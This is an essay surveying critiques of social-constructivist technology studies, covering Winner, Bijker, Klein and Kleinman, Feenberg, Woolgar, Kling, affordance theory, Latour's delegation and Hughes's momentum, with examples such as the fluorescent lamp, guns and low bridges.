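Winner's most basic complaint was that constructivists explain in detail how a technology came about but then show little interest in its consequences. A SCOT history of the tomato harvester, for example, could follow growers, engineers and plant breeders through twenty years of argument and stop when they settled on a machine. It could be accurate throughout and never mention the pickers who lost their work.

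In *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, Aibar (1996) denied that constructivists think consequences unimportant. Aibar, who had written with Bijker, argued that the older research on "impacts" treated technology as finished and society as passive. Since society is already involved in the design, he thought scholars should study how society shapes technology together with how technology affects society. He pointed to a change in technology assessment, the practice of advising governments about new technologies. Assessors had traditionally tried to identify a technology's effects and soften them. Supporters of the newer constructive technology assessment wanted to influence the design while engineers were still working on it.

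That is sensible advice, but it makes research on consequences more necessary. People can't design against a harm without some idea of what it will be, and the best evidence is usually what similar machines have done before. Aibar's reply gives scholars a reason to study design as well as effects, but it doesn't explain why constructivists had studied so few effects.

Constructivists often described technology and society as a "seamless web", in which the two develop together and nobody can say in advance where one ends. Klein and Kleinman, an American political scientist and a sociologist, objected that if this is taken literally, nobody can tell a cause from an effect. They accepted that technology and society shape each other over time, but argued that a researcher can pick a moment, treat one as fixed and ask how it affects the other. For example, someone can study how a factory's machines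 change its workforce this year even though an earlier workforce influenced the machines.

Whether constructivists neglected consequences because of their method depends on the school. Scholars who follow MacKenzie and Wajcman can study a machine's effects, so those who ignore them are merely leaving something out. Strict followers of SCOT can study only what people say the effects are. Brey noticed that constructivists were paying more attention to consequences by 1997, and that the studies of how people build consequences into machines came mainly from the social shaping and actor-network schools. This suggests that strict constructivists neglected consequences at least partly because of their method.

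### Groups that never get a say

SCOT explains a design by its relevant social groups, and Winner asked who decides which groups are relevant. Some people who will have to live with a technology have no voice in its design, in some cases because others deliberately excluded them. There may also be designs that nobody ever proposes.

Winner thought the constructivists had repeated a mistake that pluralist political scientists had made in studying power in cities. Pluralists such as Robert Dahl, who studied New Haven, Connecticut, recorded who won disputes over public decisions. Different groups won on different issues, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in the early 1960s that the powerful also win by keeping issues from coming up at all, and called the results "nondecisions". A researcher who counts only the disputes that took place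 will miss these and overestimate how evenly power is spread.

His example was computer-integrated manufacturing, in which computers link the design of a product to the machines that make it. A researcher who lists the groups that developed such a system will find managers and engineers but little sign of organized labour. An explanation based only on the listed groups would leave out the unions, although their absence may be one of the most important facts about the system.

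Aibar answered that Winner had misread the constructivists, who know that groups are unequal and that closure is seldom a democratic agreement. He added that they could already use Bijker's concept of the technological frame to find nondecisions, because people who share a frame see some problems and solutions easily and others hardly at all. Bijker (1990) wrote in *Do not despair* that within a frame "not everything is possible anymore".

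The frame helps explain one kind of nondecision, in which the designers never think of an alternative. It helps much less when outsiders have thought of one and insiders keep them out of the discussion. If a union wants a different machine but isn't invited to the meeting, a researcher has to know who called the meeting and who had the right to attend to explain the union's absence.

Bijker's procedure for finding groups makes this harder. He advised researchers to "roll a snowball" by interviewing a few participants, asking them which groups mattered, and then interviewing those groups. Klein and Kleinman pointed out that a group that never took part may never come up. The groups that do come up can also vary each time the procedure is used. In 1984 Pinch and Bijker explained the bicycle mostly through two sets of potential riders, but by 1995 Bijker had given manufacturers a larger role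 and added Parliament and advertising. Bijker's answer to the problem of missing groups was that researchers should use their judgement. That is reasonable, but to do so they need some idea of who is likely to be missing.

Stewart Russell had made related objections in 1986, in the first major response to Pinch and Bijker. In the passages that Raqib (2019) copied out in *Raqib Annotations*, Russell fully supports the aim of explaining a technology's content as a social product. But he objects to how Pinch and Bijker treat social groups, and to their evolutionary picture of variation and selection, which includes only variants that somebody proposed.

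Pinch and Bijker did not regard this as a fundamental criticism. In their reply, excerpted in STS Infrastructures' *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology*, they wrote that their model could handle completely new departures, provided that some social group had defined a problem for the new device to address. With that proviso they more or less concede Russell's point, because people who share a problem but have no organization, money or spokesman may never count as a group that has defined anything. Pinch and Bijker did say, according to a reader's summary on STS Infrastructures, that relevant groups include those who suffer from an artifact. These people therefore count in principle, but the researcher still has to find them.

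Bijker's own study of the fluorescent lamp best illustrates how much a missing group can matter. Such a lamp gives far more light than an ordinary bulb for the same electricity. In the late 1930s its makers could have promoted a high-efficiency version, which would have let households cut their electricity bills, or a high-intensity version, which gave more light and kept up the demand for power. General Electric and the electricity companies settled on the high-intensity lamp. Bijker remarks that its real designers were managers at a business meeting, not engineers at drawing boards. He also mentions in his book that nobody informed the public.

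Klein and Kleinman thought this last fact should be central to the explanation. A few large companies could meet and agree on what suited them, while millions of households could not, and had no access to the companies' meeting anyway. On this account, the lamp took the form it did partly because consumers were absent, so a researcher who lists only the participants will give an explanation that is wrong as well as incomplete. Omitting excluded groups is therefore a fault in the method itself, whereas Brey saw it only as a fault in the method's scope.

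Klein and Kleinman went too far, though, in saying that the lamp clearly did not work for consumers. Many households may have been glad of the extra light. To show that excluding consumers changed the result, someone would need evidence of what households would have chosen if they had known about both lamps.

People can also keep a group out without meaning to. Winner (2021), in *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, recalls meetings at the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency that advised the US Congress from 1972 until a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. At one meeting, about personal data on government and corporate computers, academics and think-tank experts sat at an inner rectangle of tables. Around them sat observers, often from companies with a financial interest, who sometimes joined the discussion. They usually said that assessment was fine as long as Congress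 did not interfere with business. Friendly outsiders repeatedly proposed that the agency include ordinary citizens in its work, but without success. This is Winner's recollection, decades later, of an agency he wanted to reform. Still, interviews with everyone in that room would have produced a full list of views on privacy, with few from the people whose data was being discussed.

### Whether power can explain anything

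Winner complained that constructivists describe what groups wanted and did, but not the deeper social and cultural conditions that put those groups in a position to do it. He also thought a technology may have momentum that nobody's wishes explain. Brey agreed that these objections concern the method, because they raise doubts about whether close studies of small groups can explain technical change at all.

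Bijker had already defended the constructivists on this point. He first gave *Do not despair* (1993) as a talk in 1990, before Winner's address, so he was answering earlier critics such as Russell. The journal version appeared in the same volume of *Science, Technology, & Human Values* as Winner's critique. Marxists and others wanted to explain technologies by the interests and power of the people involved. Bijker replied that interests and power themselves need explaining.

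Bijker used the fluorescent lamp to show why. General Electric was under pressure from the approaching world's fairs, fear of damage to its public image, and competition from the Claude company, which sold neon lighting. It got the new lamp past the electricity companies' resistance but had to accept the high-intensity design. One could conclude that either General Electric or the electricity companies had more power. He thought either conclusion would beg the question, because researchers tend to infer a group's power from its success and then use that power to explain the success.

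The warning is fair, and many accounts of powerful interests are circular in this way. Analysts can avoid the circle by finding evidence of power that does not depend on the outcome. Klein and Kleinman found some in Bijker's own book, which reports that the lamp makers knew they could not promote lighting without the electricity companies' help. That dependence existed before the dispute ended, and it explains why the makers gave way on the design without anyone having to decide which side was more powerful in general. It also implies that a manufacturer with its own route to customers would have given way less.

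Bijker did not keep to his own rule either. He accepted that a researcher must treat some parts of the world as fixed, and in the lamp study he took General Electric as given while he explained the lamp. That is very close to what Klein and Kleinman recommend. His general theory also sorts cases by how power is distributed. He expects many innovations, some of them radical, when no group dominates, as in the early years of the bicycle, and conventional ones when one group can insist on its own definition of the problem. When entrenched groups confront each other, as with the lamp, he expects a design that fits the habits of both. These predictions are sensible, but they start with a dominant group already in place and do not explain how it came to dominate.

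A study of cars in the rural United States by Ronald Kline and Pinch (1996) has the same gap. They found that opposition to the car faded as makers produced vehicles that could handle country roads, and they wrote that its advantages became "all too clear cut". Klein and Kleinman thought this odd coming from constructivists, who should treat a machine's advantages as open to interpretation. Some country people presumably went on objecting. To explain why they failed, one would have to know how they organized themselves, what money they had, and how the car industry responded. Kline and Pinch's explanation, which relies on what the car could do, may well be right, since a car that can get through mud is more useful to a farmer than one that can't. But it leaves out what means the opponents had to resist.

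Russell had put the general point most clearly when he wrote that an explanation of technical change has to cover both what groups think of an artifact and "what they are able to do about it". He favoured labour process theory, a Marxist approach that Harry Braverman had revived in the 1970s. Its central claim is that employers choose machines that take skill away from workers, because workers without special skills are cheaper and easier to control.

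Pinch and Bijker replied that they had wanted to review research on the content of technology, and that labour process theorists had not yet produced a body of work on how society shapes that content. This was a fair description of much Marxist writing, which treated machinery in general terms, but less fair to Noble's comparison of machine tools.

In 1996 Pinch conceded that the critics had a point about structure and power. He attributed the gap to SCOT's early focus on design, not to an inherent limitation. He was partly right, since a researcher studying a relevant social group can ask how much money it had. But SCOT's method did not require that question, and Bijker's advice to "follow the actors" discouraged it. Researchers who follow that advice use only the categories that participants themselves recognize, and people are often unaware of their own advantages.

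### An attempt to repair SCOT

Klein and Kleinman wanted to keep SCOT's groups, meanings and closure but add structure, by which they meant the formal and informal "rules of play" that give some people more resources and opportunities than others. People made these rules and can change them, but a group trying to influence a design at any given moment has to deal with the rules as they are.

Some rules determine who can take part in design decisions. An organization may let managers join only in decisions at their own level, or also in those at every level below, and the two arrangements can produce different designs. Other rules determine how an argument ends. A company that depends on another for supplies may have to accept a design that does not suit it, in which case the apparent agreement is really the weaker side giving in. Klein and Kleinman wondered whether something similar had happened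 with the bicycle. A manufacturer might have threatened to stop sponsoring racers who disliked a feature, or an upcoming trade fair might have forced everyone to stop arguing. They offered no evidence for either, but a historian could look for it in company records.

The groups that influence a technology may also have formed for reasons unrelated to it. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, the agency that built dams and power stations in the American South from the 1930s. Local farming groups influenced its development. They had formed through earlier government programmes to advise farmers, rather than around a shared view of dams. In a region without those programmes, different groups might have influenced the same project, and it might have turned out differently.

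How much a group can do also depends on its resources. Klein and Kleinman list money, influence over public policy, support from ideas that most people take for granted, and a link to an older technology that people already like. The bicycle illustrates several of these. Labourers could not afford the early machines, so makers had no commercial reason to consider what labourers wanted. Once magistrates and police officials had taken up cycling, the highway authorities began to listen to complaints about the roads. Victorian ideas of propriety could influence design without anyone arguing for them, because manufacturers had grown up with the same ideas.

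From these resources, and from how well each side is organized, Klein and Kleinman derive expectations about who will control a design.

| Situation | What Klein and Kleinman expect |
|---|---|
| A few large producers sell to scattered households | Producers shape the product, and households can only refuse to buy it |
| One supplier sells machinery to many small firms with no common organization | The supplier dictates the design |
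| Employers face weak or divided unions | Employers dictate the design of production machinery |
| Business, labour and the state are all highly organized | They negotiate the design |
| A government agency is the only customer | The agency has more influence than the contractor, unless the contractor can find other buyers |

These expectations are not surprising, but they improve on SCOT because they could turn out to be wrong. Noble's machine tools are one way to test them. If Klein and Kleinman are right, factories in countries with strong unions should have been more likely to adopt tools that leave control with the machinist, and factories in countries with weak unions should have preferred tools that move it to the office. If factories everywhere adopted the same design, the organization of labour would matter less than they think, and cost or technical performance might matter more.

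Klein and Kleinman did not run tests of this kind and said that the empirical work remained to be done. Their examples mostly reinterpret cases that others had already written up, and it is easy to find power at work in a case when the outcome is already known.

Klein and Kleinman's examples also do not always agree. On American weapons, they cite Gordon Adams, who found that a small circle makes most procurement decisions and can keep others out, and Thomas McNaugher, who found that so many groups gain access that project managers keep adding features and never finish the design. These findings could both be right if, for instance, the many groups all come from inside the circle. A theory about rules of access should specify when access is open and when it is closed, but Klein and Kleinman leave this unresolved. McNaugher's findings also complicate their view of the state as a strong customer,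 because a government may be the only buyer of a missile and still be too divided to agree on its requirements.

### The refusal to judge

Winner's moral objection was the harshest. He thought that an analyst who treats every group's view of a machine as one interpretation among others, and declines to say which is right, ends up looking at injustice with "precision equanimity". He wanted students of technology to have core moral concerns that would give them grounds to oppose a particular development.

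Aibar replied that the constructivists' relativism is only a rule for doing research and does not imply that all machines are equally good. Bijker had made the same defence with a story about Voltaire. Accused of destroying morality by denying God, Voltaire supposedly answered that some things were still forbidden, but for different reasons. The story is doubtful, since Voltaire believed in a God, but the argument does not depend on it. A sociologist can explain why people supported a missile without approving of it, just as a historian can explain why people supported a tyrant without approving of him.

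So the method does not require indifference. But Aibar went further and criticized Winner for wanting to judge from a privileged position. He argued that each side in a dispute over technology has its own reasons and experts, and that no neutral judge can settle the matter. He thought weaker groups usually know their interests quite well and need practical help in pursuing them, not moral advice from philosophers.

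This is partly fair, because philosophers have not always been good at finding out what factory workers want. But Aibar also wrote that society should handle these disputes more democratically and give weaker groups more influence. That is a good moral position, close to the core of moral concerns that Winner asked for, and Aibar needs reasons for it that someone who prefers rule by experts could not dismiss as one more interpretation.

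The method also limits how much practical help an analyst can give. Suppose residents believe a factory is poisoning them, and the owner denies it. Constructivists can show that the owner's experts made debatable assumptions. Bijker had this in mind when he suggested using constructivist work to "debunk" what the powerful have built. But the owner can hire someone to do the same to the residents' evidence, and a company often gains when a question stays open. At some point the residents need somebody to say that the water contains lead. An analyst who follows the rule of symmetry strictly cannot say this, at least while working as an analyst.

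Russell thought research should instead start with a political commitment to showing that other technologies are possible and to opening technological development to people who have no access to it. He observed that some of the most satisfying analyses of technologies had come from the movements that opposed them. These movements have a strong reason to look for alternatives and for faults, so their analyses need the same checking as a company's.

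Elam (1994), in *Anti anticonstructivism or laying the fears of a Langdon Winner to rest*, considered Winner's alarm about constructivism more destructive than constructivism itself. Winner replied in the same issue. The double negative in Elam's title comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, whose lecture "Anti Anti-Relativism" attacked the fear of relativism without defending relativism. Geertz's strategy works well against the prediction, for which there is little evidence, that relativism will leave people unable to tell right from wrong. It doesn't answer the complaint that constructivists overlook excluded groups, which would be just as serious if every constructivist had firm moral views.

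Many of them did have such views. Bijker, who still felt bound to the ideals of the Dutch "science and society" movement, described the academic research of the 1980s as a detour to collect "ammunition" for struggles with political and technological authorities, and thought it was time to return to those struggles. He proposed work on school science teaching, public exhibitions and ways for citizens to control technology. Aibar admitted that the new sociologists were not yet explicitly concerned enough with politics, and warned that without this concern their field might become purely academic. In the following decade Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues, in *Science Studies and Activism*, reported that a growing number of scholars were finding ways to express their political concerns in their work, and suggested "reconstructivist" agendas for doing more of this.

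Accepting the field's Bernal Prize in 2020, Winner complained that its scholars often describe the culture of innovation but less often criticize the reasons for it. He also thought their warnings came too late. Shoshana Zuboff had studied digital surveillance for well over a decade before she published *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* in 2019, and Winner wished she had driven through Boston years earlier with a loudspeaker on the roof. These complaints are about scholars' courage and timing, and they also apply to many people who don't know the rule of symmetry.

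### Feenberg's critical constructivism

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg tried to combine constructivism with its critics' concerns about power. He drew on Marx and on the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who feared that technical reason had become a form of domination. In *Critical Constructivism*, he keeps the constructivists' claim that a technology could have taken another form, but adds that in capitalist societies the people who choose the form usually belong to the same group.

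Feenberg starts by asking why, if designs are open, factories in the Soviet Union looked so much like those in the West, with managers giving orders and workers tending machines. He answers that the Soviets imported Western machines and management methods together, and that the machines brought this arrangement with them. A determinist would say instead that modern industry requires it. The arrangement had a social origin in the West, where owners employed people who had no stake in the firm and so favoured machines that set the pace and required little skill.

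Feenberg's main concept is operational autonomy, the freedom of managers to make technical decisions without answering to the people they affect. A manager with this freedom will look for the most efficient design, but efficiency depends on which costs somebody has to count. If a firm pays for coal but not for the damage from smoke, a furnace that saves coal and pours out smoke is the efficient choice. Engineers learn to build such furnaces, textbooks describe them as good practice, and after a generation the firm's interests have become part of ordinary technical knowledge. Feenberg does not think this takes a conspiracy, or even bad engineering. He calls the result a technical code, the point at which social demands and technical requirements meet in a standard design.

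This account improves on a simpler Marxist one in which capitalists impose irrational machines on everyone else. It fits the tomato harvester, which favoured large farms though nobody planned this. Feenberg also differs from Engels in thinking that workers could elect their coordinators, or that skilled staff could keep the right to advise, as teachers once did in many schools. On this view, hierarchy comes mostly from who holds the position of coordinator, and managers then choose machines that help them keep that position.

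People outside the firm can change the code, usually after a technology has begun to harm them. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed the colour and smell of their tap water, and a scientist tested it for them and found lead. Engineers could then turn the residents' complaint into a specification. Feenberg takes this as a model of how ordinary people and experts can work together. Sometimes a new design satisfies both sides of a dispute, as he thinks the electric car does for commuters and environmentalists. Once engineers have adopted such a change, people tend to forget that anyone had to protest for it. Feenberg concedes that the public can also be badly wrong, as in the movement against vaccination.

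His account of power has weaknesses. He asserts that capitalism is a structure that cannot be reduced to the actions of particular groups, but leaves the argument for this to other writers. The Soviet case also supports his account less than it seems to, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons for wanting obedient factory workers and might have built the same hierarchy around machines of their own design.

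The critics' theory also risks fitting any outcome, because they can cite a design that favours managers as evidence of managers' power and one that favours the public as evidence that the public fought back. A scholar who claims that a design encodes a dominant interest should therefore be able to name a working alternative that other people would have preferred and that managers rejected because it weakened their control. Noble's record/playback machine tool may meet this standard. The high-efficiency fluorescent lamp comes close, although the electricity companies were protecting their sales more than their authority.

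## Whether a technology's effects depend on how people interpret it

Winner and Feenberg both assumed that machines do things to people, and wrote about who gains and who loses. The sociologist Steve Woolgar, who had read the story of the Long Island bridges ironically, questioned that assumption. He argued that nobody can say what a machine does without interpreting it, and that sociologists should explain the interpretation.

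*Artifacts as Social Agents* (Brey, 2005) uses the contraceptive pill to illustrate the disagreement. Two people can agree that women gained sexual freedom as the pill spread, and would not have gained it without the pill, but disagree about what the pill did. One may say the pill freed women, while the other may say a sexual revolution was already under way and the people in it made the pill important by using it for their own purposes.

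### Technology as text

Woolgar compared a machine to a text. A novel can support several readings, and which one prevails depends on critics and teachers as well as on the words. Users likewise "read" a machine, while manuals, advertisements and experts steer them towards one reading. Woolgar called this "configuring the user". Land (2005), in *Technology, Text, Subject*, gives the example of a computer's case, which keeps most people away from the working parts. A warning that tampering will void the warranty puts off many of the rest, though some people still run their computers with the case open.

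In *The Machine at Work*, Grint and Woolgar (1997) used this idea to criticize most earlier theories of technology. They accused even opponents of determinism of "technicism", their term for treating a machine's capacities as facts that need no explanation. Michel Callon, for instance, had written that the catalysts in an experimental electric car's power source failed. Grint and Woolgar thought he should have asked who said so, and why that version of events prevailed.

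Such questions are worth asking because people often mistake a convention for a property of an object. Wealthy Victorians kept a hard, plain bench in the hallway where servants and tradesmen had to wait, beneath an ornate mirror and carved hat hooks. The anthropologist Bryan Pfaffenberger, whose study Brey discusses, found that householders justified the bench on grounds of hygiene, saying that people who had travelled on public transport would soil upholstery with street dirt. A sociologist of the time might well have recorded "resists dirt" as a fact about the bench, and missed that it was there partly to remind the people waiting there of their low status. Woolgar thought that whatever seems self-evident about a machine today may be a prejudice of the same kind.

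There is also a political case for this scepticism. In *Ghouls in the machine*, a review of the book, Millar was convinced that it enriches political debate by exposing more alternatives. If a manager announces that a new system requires fewer staff, the staff are better off knowing that this is an interpretation and that they can ask for the evidence.

Grint and Woolgar accepted that people can't interpret a machine however they like ("not any construction is possible"), but denied that the machine's intrinsic properties account for the interpretations people arrive at. That makes it hard to see where the limits come from. If the machine itself can't be part of the explanation, only social causes are left, such as the authority of whoever is speaking.

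### The gun

Rob Kling, an American who studied the social effects of computers, thought that this approach left critics of technology with nothing to criticize. He used guns as a counterexample, because it is much easier to kill soldiers with bullets than with roses. Grint and Woolgar responded in "Computers, Guns, and Roses" (1992). According to Schyfter's *Entangled Ontologies* (2009), they argued that the process by which the bullet "achieves relevance is irredeemably social", not that the bullet is irrelevant.

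Examples in their favour are easy to find. Most people learn of a shooting from witnesses, police officers and doctors. A pathologist decides which mark is the entry wound, and whether the victim died of the bullet or of a later infection. A court decides whether the killing was murder or self-defence. All of them rely on training and rules that other people could have drawn up differently.

Kling replied in "When Gunfire Shatters Bone" (1992) that Grint and Woolgar treated all talk about technologies as "arbitrary social fictions", and so left technology out of their sociology of technology. He was concerned about gun violence in Los Angeles and thought research on it would be politically useless if researchers could not discuss the gun itself.

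The exchange conflated several claims. Kling would be wrong only if a gun's effects were nothing beyond the descriptions of them. Grint and Woolgar had good grounds for saying that those descriptions are social, and the effects do vary with the social setting, but neither point shows that the effects are only descriptions.

All descriptions are social, including descriptions of people. Land noticed that when Grint and Woolgar ask "who says?", they assume there are speakers with motives, whom an analyst can understand. If sociologists can know a catalyst only through accounts of it, it is unclear how they could know an engineer more directly. Land's solution was to doubt the engineer as well. One could instead accept, with the usual caution, that researchers can find out about both.

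What a gun does depends a great deal on the setting. A wound that kills a man on a remote farm might not kill him a few streets from a surgical team. Pistols kept in locked cabinets probably lead to a different number of deaths than pistols kept in glove compartments. But these are differences in what happens to people, as well as in how anyone describes it, and the bullet has to hit somebody in every case. Kling could accept all of this, and it would help him, because he wanted to know why guns did so much harm in one city.

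The claim that effects are only descriptions fails for the gun. Suppose everyone in a room believes a pistol is unloaded, and it goes off. Their shared interpretation does not protect the person in front of the barrel. Woolgar could answer that this story is also an account, told by people who already believe in bullets. It is, but that only repeats the point that descriptions are social, and the wound exists apart from the account people need to report it.

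In the passage about relevance, Grint and Woolgar made the modest claim, and Kling's phrase about fictions was unfair to it. But in 1995 they wrote that the politics of technology come from "the gaze of the human" and do not lie in the machine. Few would disagree if that means only that people have to decide whether a death matters, but the pistol is a counterexample if it means that the machine has no effect on who dies.

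Schyfter, who interviewed motorcyclists in Costa Rica for his thesis, proposed a way to settle the dispute. He argued that an object is a gun or a motorcycle only because a community understands and uses it as one, and quoted the philosopher Clive Lawson, who thought that a hammer would stop being a hammer if human societies ceased to exist. This is a reasonable account of what makes something a hammer, but Kling and Winner were asking what an object does to people. A hammer that falls on someone will hurt them even if they have never heard of hammers. Schyfter himself finds the politics of guns partly in the material consequences of using them, which concedes most of Kling's argument.

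### Affordances

In *Technologies, Texts and Affordances*, the British sociologist Ian Hutchby (2001) looked for a position between technological determinism and the view that technologies are texts open to interpretation. He borrowed the concept of affordances from the psychologist James Gibson. Affordances are the actions that an object's properties make possible for a given user, whatever that user thinks of the object. In Gibson's example, a person can grasp an object only if it has opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand. An adult can therefore grasp a brick that a baby can't, however either of them interprets the brick.

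Hutchby applied the concept to one of Grint and Woolgar's own cases. The makers of a new educational computer asked a potential user named Ruth to connect a printer while they watched and filmed her. She studied the manual and the machine, could not connect the printer, and asked Nina, one of the observers, for help. Nina and her colleagues inspected the computer and said the task was impossible, and Ruth was relieved that it was "not just me being thick". The observers had given her the lead for an earlier model, which did not fit the socket.

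Grint and Woolgar emphasized identity and authority in this episode, because the insiders, unlike Ruth, could speak for the machine. Hutchby answered that she failed because the connector and the socket were incompatible. Authority helps explain why Ruth blamed herself and why everyone stopped looking once Nina had spoken, but not why Ruth couldn't plug in the lead, since Nina couldn't have plugged it in either.

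Bloomfield, Latham and Vurdubakis (2010), in *Bodies, Technologies and Action Possibilities*, agreed that the mismatch was a necessary part of the explanation but objected to the idea that an object simply possesses its affordances. A post-box lets people send letters only where somebody maintains a postal service, and a fire is good for cooking only while someone keeps it under control. Nor can anyone list all of an object's affordances in advance. In 1970 the Australian strongman Leon Sampson won a prize of 20,000 Australian dollars by eating a car, which most people would say does not afford eating.

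Brian Rappert made a related objection to Hutchby in 2003. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, he argued that sociologists should investigate affordances rather than treat them as the end of an explanation. Rappert was right to worry about this, because when people disagree about what a device makes possible, an analyst who simply lists its affordances takes a side without arguing for it.

In his reply the same year, Hutchby defended the concept as a corrective to research that put people's representations of technology first. Bloomfield and colleagues thought he often had the order wrong, since an architect's plan comes before the building. But they cited the same reply when they conceded that people who renegotiate what a device can do still rely on shared understandings of material limits. Although the plan comes first, a building that follows a bad plan can still have physical faults,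 such as a leaking roof.

Bloomfield and colleagues' fieldwork supports Hutchby more than they acknowledge. They followed a charity scheme in north-west England that gave reconditioned computers to housebound disabled people. One of these people, whom they call Jim, had cerebral palsy and used a wheelchair. His computer came from an industrial donor and its plug didn't fit a domestic socket, so the scheme's coordinator replaced it. The only surface Jim could reach was a kitchen unit where he also ate. Nine months later he had a shelf at the right height for his wheelchair, but he couldn't see a keyboard that lay flat on it, so his support worker tilted the keyboard with a wedge of wood and some Blu-Tack. Jim had meanwhile learned to use an ordinary mouse, to everyone's surprise, and had sent back the special one.

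Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that affordances emerge from the relations between people and things. There is good evidence that Jim's body, helpers and furniture all mattered. But his helpers overcame most of the obstacles by altering objects, and they did not get the plug into the wall by reinterpreting it. Bloomfield and colleagues also discuss the engineers of Apollo 13, who had square air filters and round sockets. The engineers similarly changed the equipment, saving the crew with an adapter made of suit hoses, cardboard, plastic bags and duct tape.

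Another member of the scheme, Linda, had severe multiple sclerosis and had used her computer for typing. She had to stop when she received a new wheelchair that had no tray for the keyboard. Her volunteer had also left the scheme before connecting her to the internet. As far as the study reports, nobody disagreed about what the computer was for or thought that Linda should not have it. Whether someone can get round obstacles like these depends on help and money, which are not evenly distributed.

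### Work that people hand over to things

Bruno Latour asked what people would have to do if a device were not there, using doors, keys and seat belts as examples in *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour 1992). Suppose guests at a hotel keep leaving the front door open. The manager can put up a notice, which guests may ignore, or pay a porter to mind the door all day. The manager can also fit a mechanical door-closer, which shuts the door without a paid porter. Latour called this transfer of a task from a person to a device "delegation".

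A speed bump is a similar case. A town that wants cars to slow down outside a school could post a police officer there, but a bump is cheaper and works at night. Some drivers slow down for the children's sake and others only to protect their cars, so traffic slows even though drivers may see the bump quite differently. Delegation can also have unintended effects. A stiff door-closer makes it harder for a small child or a frail visitor to get in, whereas a porter can hold the door for them.

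Many tasks delegated to artifacts still depend on some cooperation from people. Hotels attach heavy weights to room keys so that guests will leave them at the desk, but a determined guest can still walk off with one. Brey distinguishes weak physical constraints like this, which people can counter with some effort, from strong ones, which make an action physically impossible. His main example of a strong one is a bridge too low for a bus. The boundary depends partly on what people know how to do. For a short period, new cars in the United States would not start until the driver and front passenger had fastened their seat belts. That was a strong constraint for most drivers, but not for one who could disable the wiring. The Society Pages, a sociology website, uses a finer scale, on which a device may request, demand, allow or encourage an action. Facebook encourages people to post by asking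 what is on their mind.

Actor-network theorists such as Latour described people and things in the same terms. One of them, John Law, wrote that in this approach "entities have no inherent qualities". *Working with Substance*, an article on the theory, quotes this line as a clear statement of the theory's view. On this view, a traffic light's ability to direct cars belongs to the whole network of drivers, cables, roads and lamps, and a red light and a concrete barrier can count as the same sort of thing because both stop cars.

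Brey accepted that this vocabulary brings out similarities, such as the one between the porter and the door-closer, but thought it lost too much detail. People can resist a symbol by answering it with another, but they usually have to remove a physical barrier or go round it. He also pointed out that if an analyst describes people and things in the same terms, nobody in particular can be responsible or oppressed. This is a serious problem for anyone who shares Winner's concerns, because if Robert Moses did mean to keep people off the beach, the blame belongs to him and not to his bridges.

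Brey himself thought that an artifact's effects come partly from its material design and partly from social processes, and that an analyst can usually tell how much each contributes. Dressing baby girls in pink encourages people to treat them as sweet and passive only because of a convention about pink. A locked door keeps out anyone who can't unlock or force it, whatever they believe about doors. Western sofas with separate cushions discourage people from sitting across the gap both by convention, which makes it rude, and by design, which makes it uncomfortable.

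Brey was willing to say that artifacts act, in the sense that they contribute to what happens. In *Material Parts in Social Structures*, Elder-Vass instead attributes effects to people and objects in combination. The difference matters little to a critic of a particular technology, because both would agree that removing or replacing the object can change the outcome even when the people stay the same.

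### What "political force" has to mean

To show that a technology has political force, a critic must find a constraint that remains however the people who face it interpret the technology. The critic has a case if the device would still stop those people, and leave them with less power or access than others, even after they learned everything its makers know and rejected its intended meaning. For example, a bus that is too tall for a low bridge can't pass under it, however the driver interprets the bridge.

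Pinch (2010), in *On making infrastructure visible*, argues for a return to studying technologies in everyday life. Some of his examples are good tests of whether a technology's effects depend on how people interpret it. One is the eruv, a symbolic boundary, often a wire strung between poles, inside which observant Jews may carry things on the Sabbath. It matters a great deal to people who accept the religious law, but anyone else can walk past without noticing it. Another example is traffic-calming devices, such as speed bumps, which slow even drivers who think they are a waste of public money.

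The test needs one more step, because a law can also keep its effect however the people subject to it interpret it. A driver who thinks the ban on buses is absurd still has to pay the fine. The critic therefore also has to ask what would happen if the people in charge changed their minds. On Moses's parkways, the ban would end but the low overpasses would remain. The hallway bench now looks like a weaker example than it did at first. A tradesman who found it funny would still have had to wait there, but only because the householder would not let him in.

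Winner's claim about the atom bomb also has to change. Brey argued that the immediate cause of the strict chain of command is people's belief that the bomb is lethal, more than its actual lethality. If generals somehow came to think the bomb was harmless, they might stop guarding it and let the chain of command lapse, even though the bomb would be just as dangerous. As with plutonium, a government will keep tight control only if it knows the danger and wants to avoid it.

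A constraint can also be easier for one group to change than for another. A cash machine cancels the transaction if the customer takes too long. Someone who reads slowly can't avoid this by thinking differently about the machine, but the bank may be able to change the time limit by altering a few lines of software.

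## How hard it is to undo an established technology

Constructivists take some comfort from people's ability to undo what other people have made. A bank can reprogram its cash machines, and New York could rebuild its overpasses, though at far greater cost. In his reply to Winner, Aibar wrote that closure is never definitive and that people can always reopen a black box "provided that enough work is done". He concluded that there is no privileged moment for bringing a technology under democratic control, whereas Winner thought people have by far the most choice at the beginning.

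Aibar's claim is true but uninformative until someone says how much work is enough and who has to do it. A city government can remove a motorway, but someone who lives beside it usually can't. Scholars of technology call an established technology's resistance to change or removal its obduracy. Their explanations of obduracy differ on who could overcome it.

### Momentum

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of electric power, studied whole systems rather than single machines. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), he counts turbines, high-voltage lines, investment banks, regulators, engineering schools and public opinion among the parts of an electricity system. He thought such a system gains momentum as it grows. In *Momentum*, Feenberg explains this as the system's tendency to continue in the same direction once people have made and carried out the basic decisions.

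Much of the momentum comes from people and organizations with a stake in the system. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) quotes Hughes's list, which includes businesses, government agencies, professional societies and schools. A bank that has lent money for a power station wants the station to keep running, and an engineer who has spent years learning one kind of equipment would rather not start again with another. Elmer Sperry, who invented a gyrocompass for ships, seldom found a manufacturer willing to give up a product line it had invested heavily in, so he often had to set up a new business to make and sell a new device.

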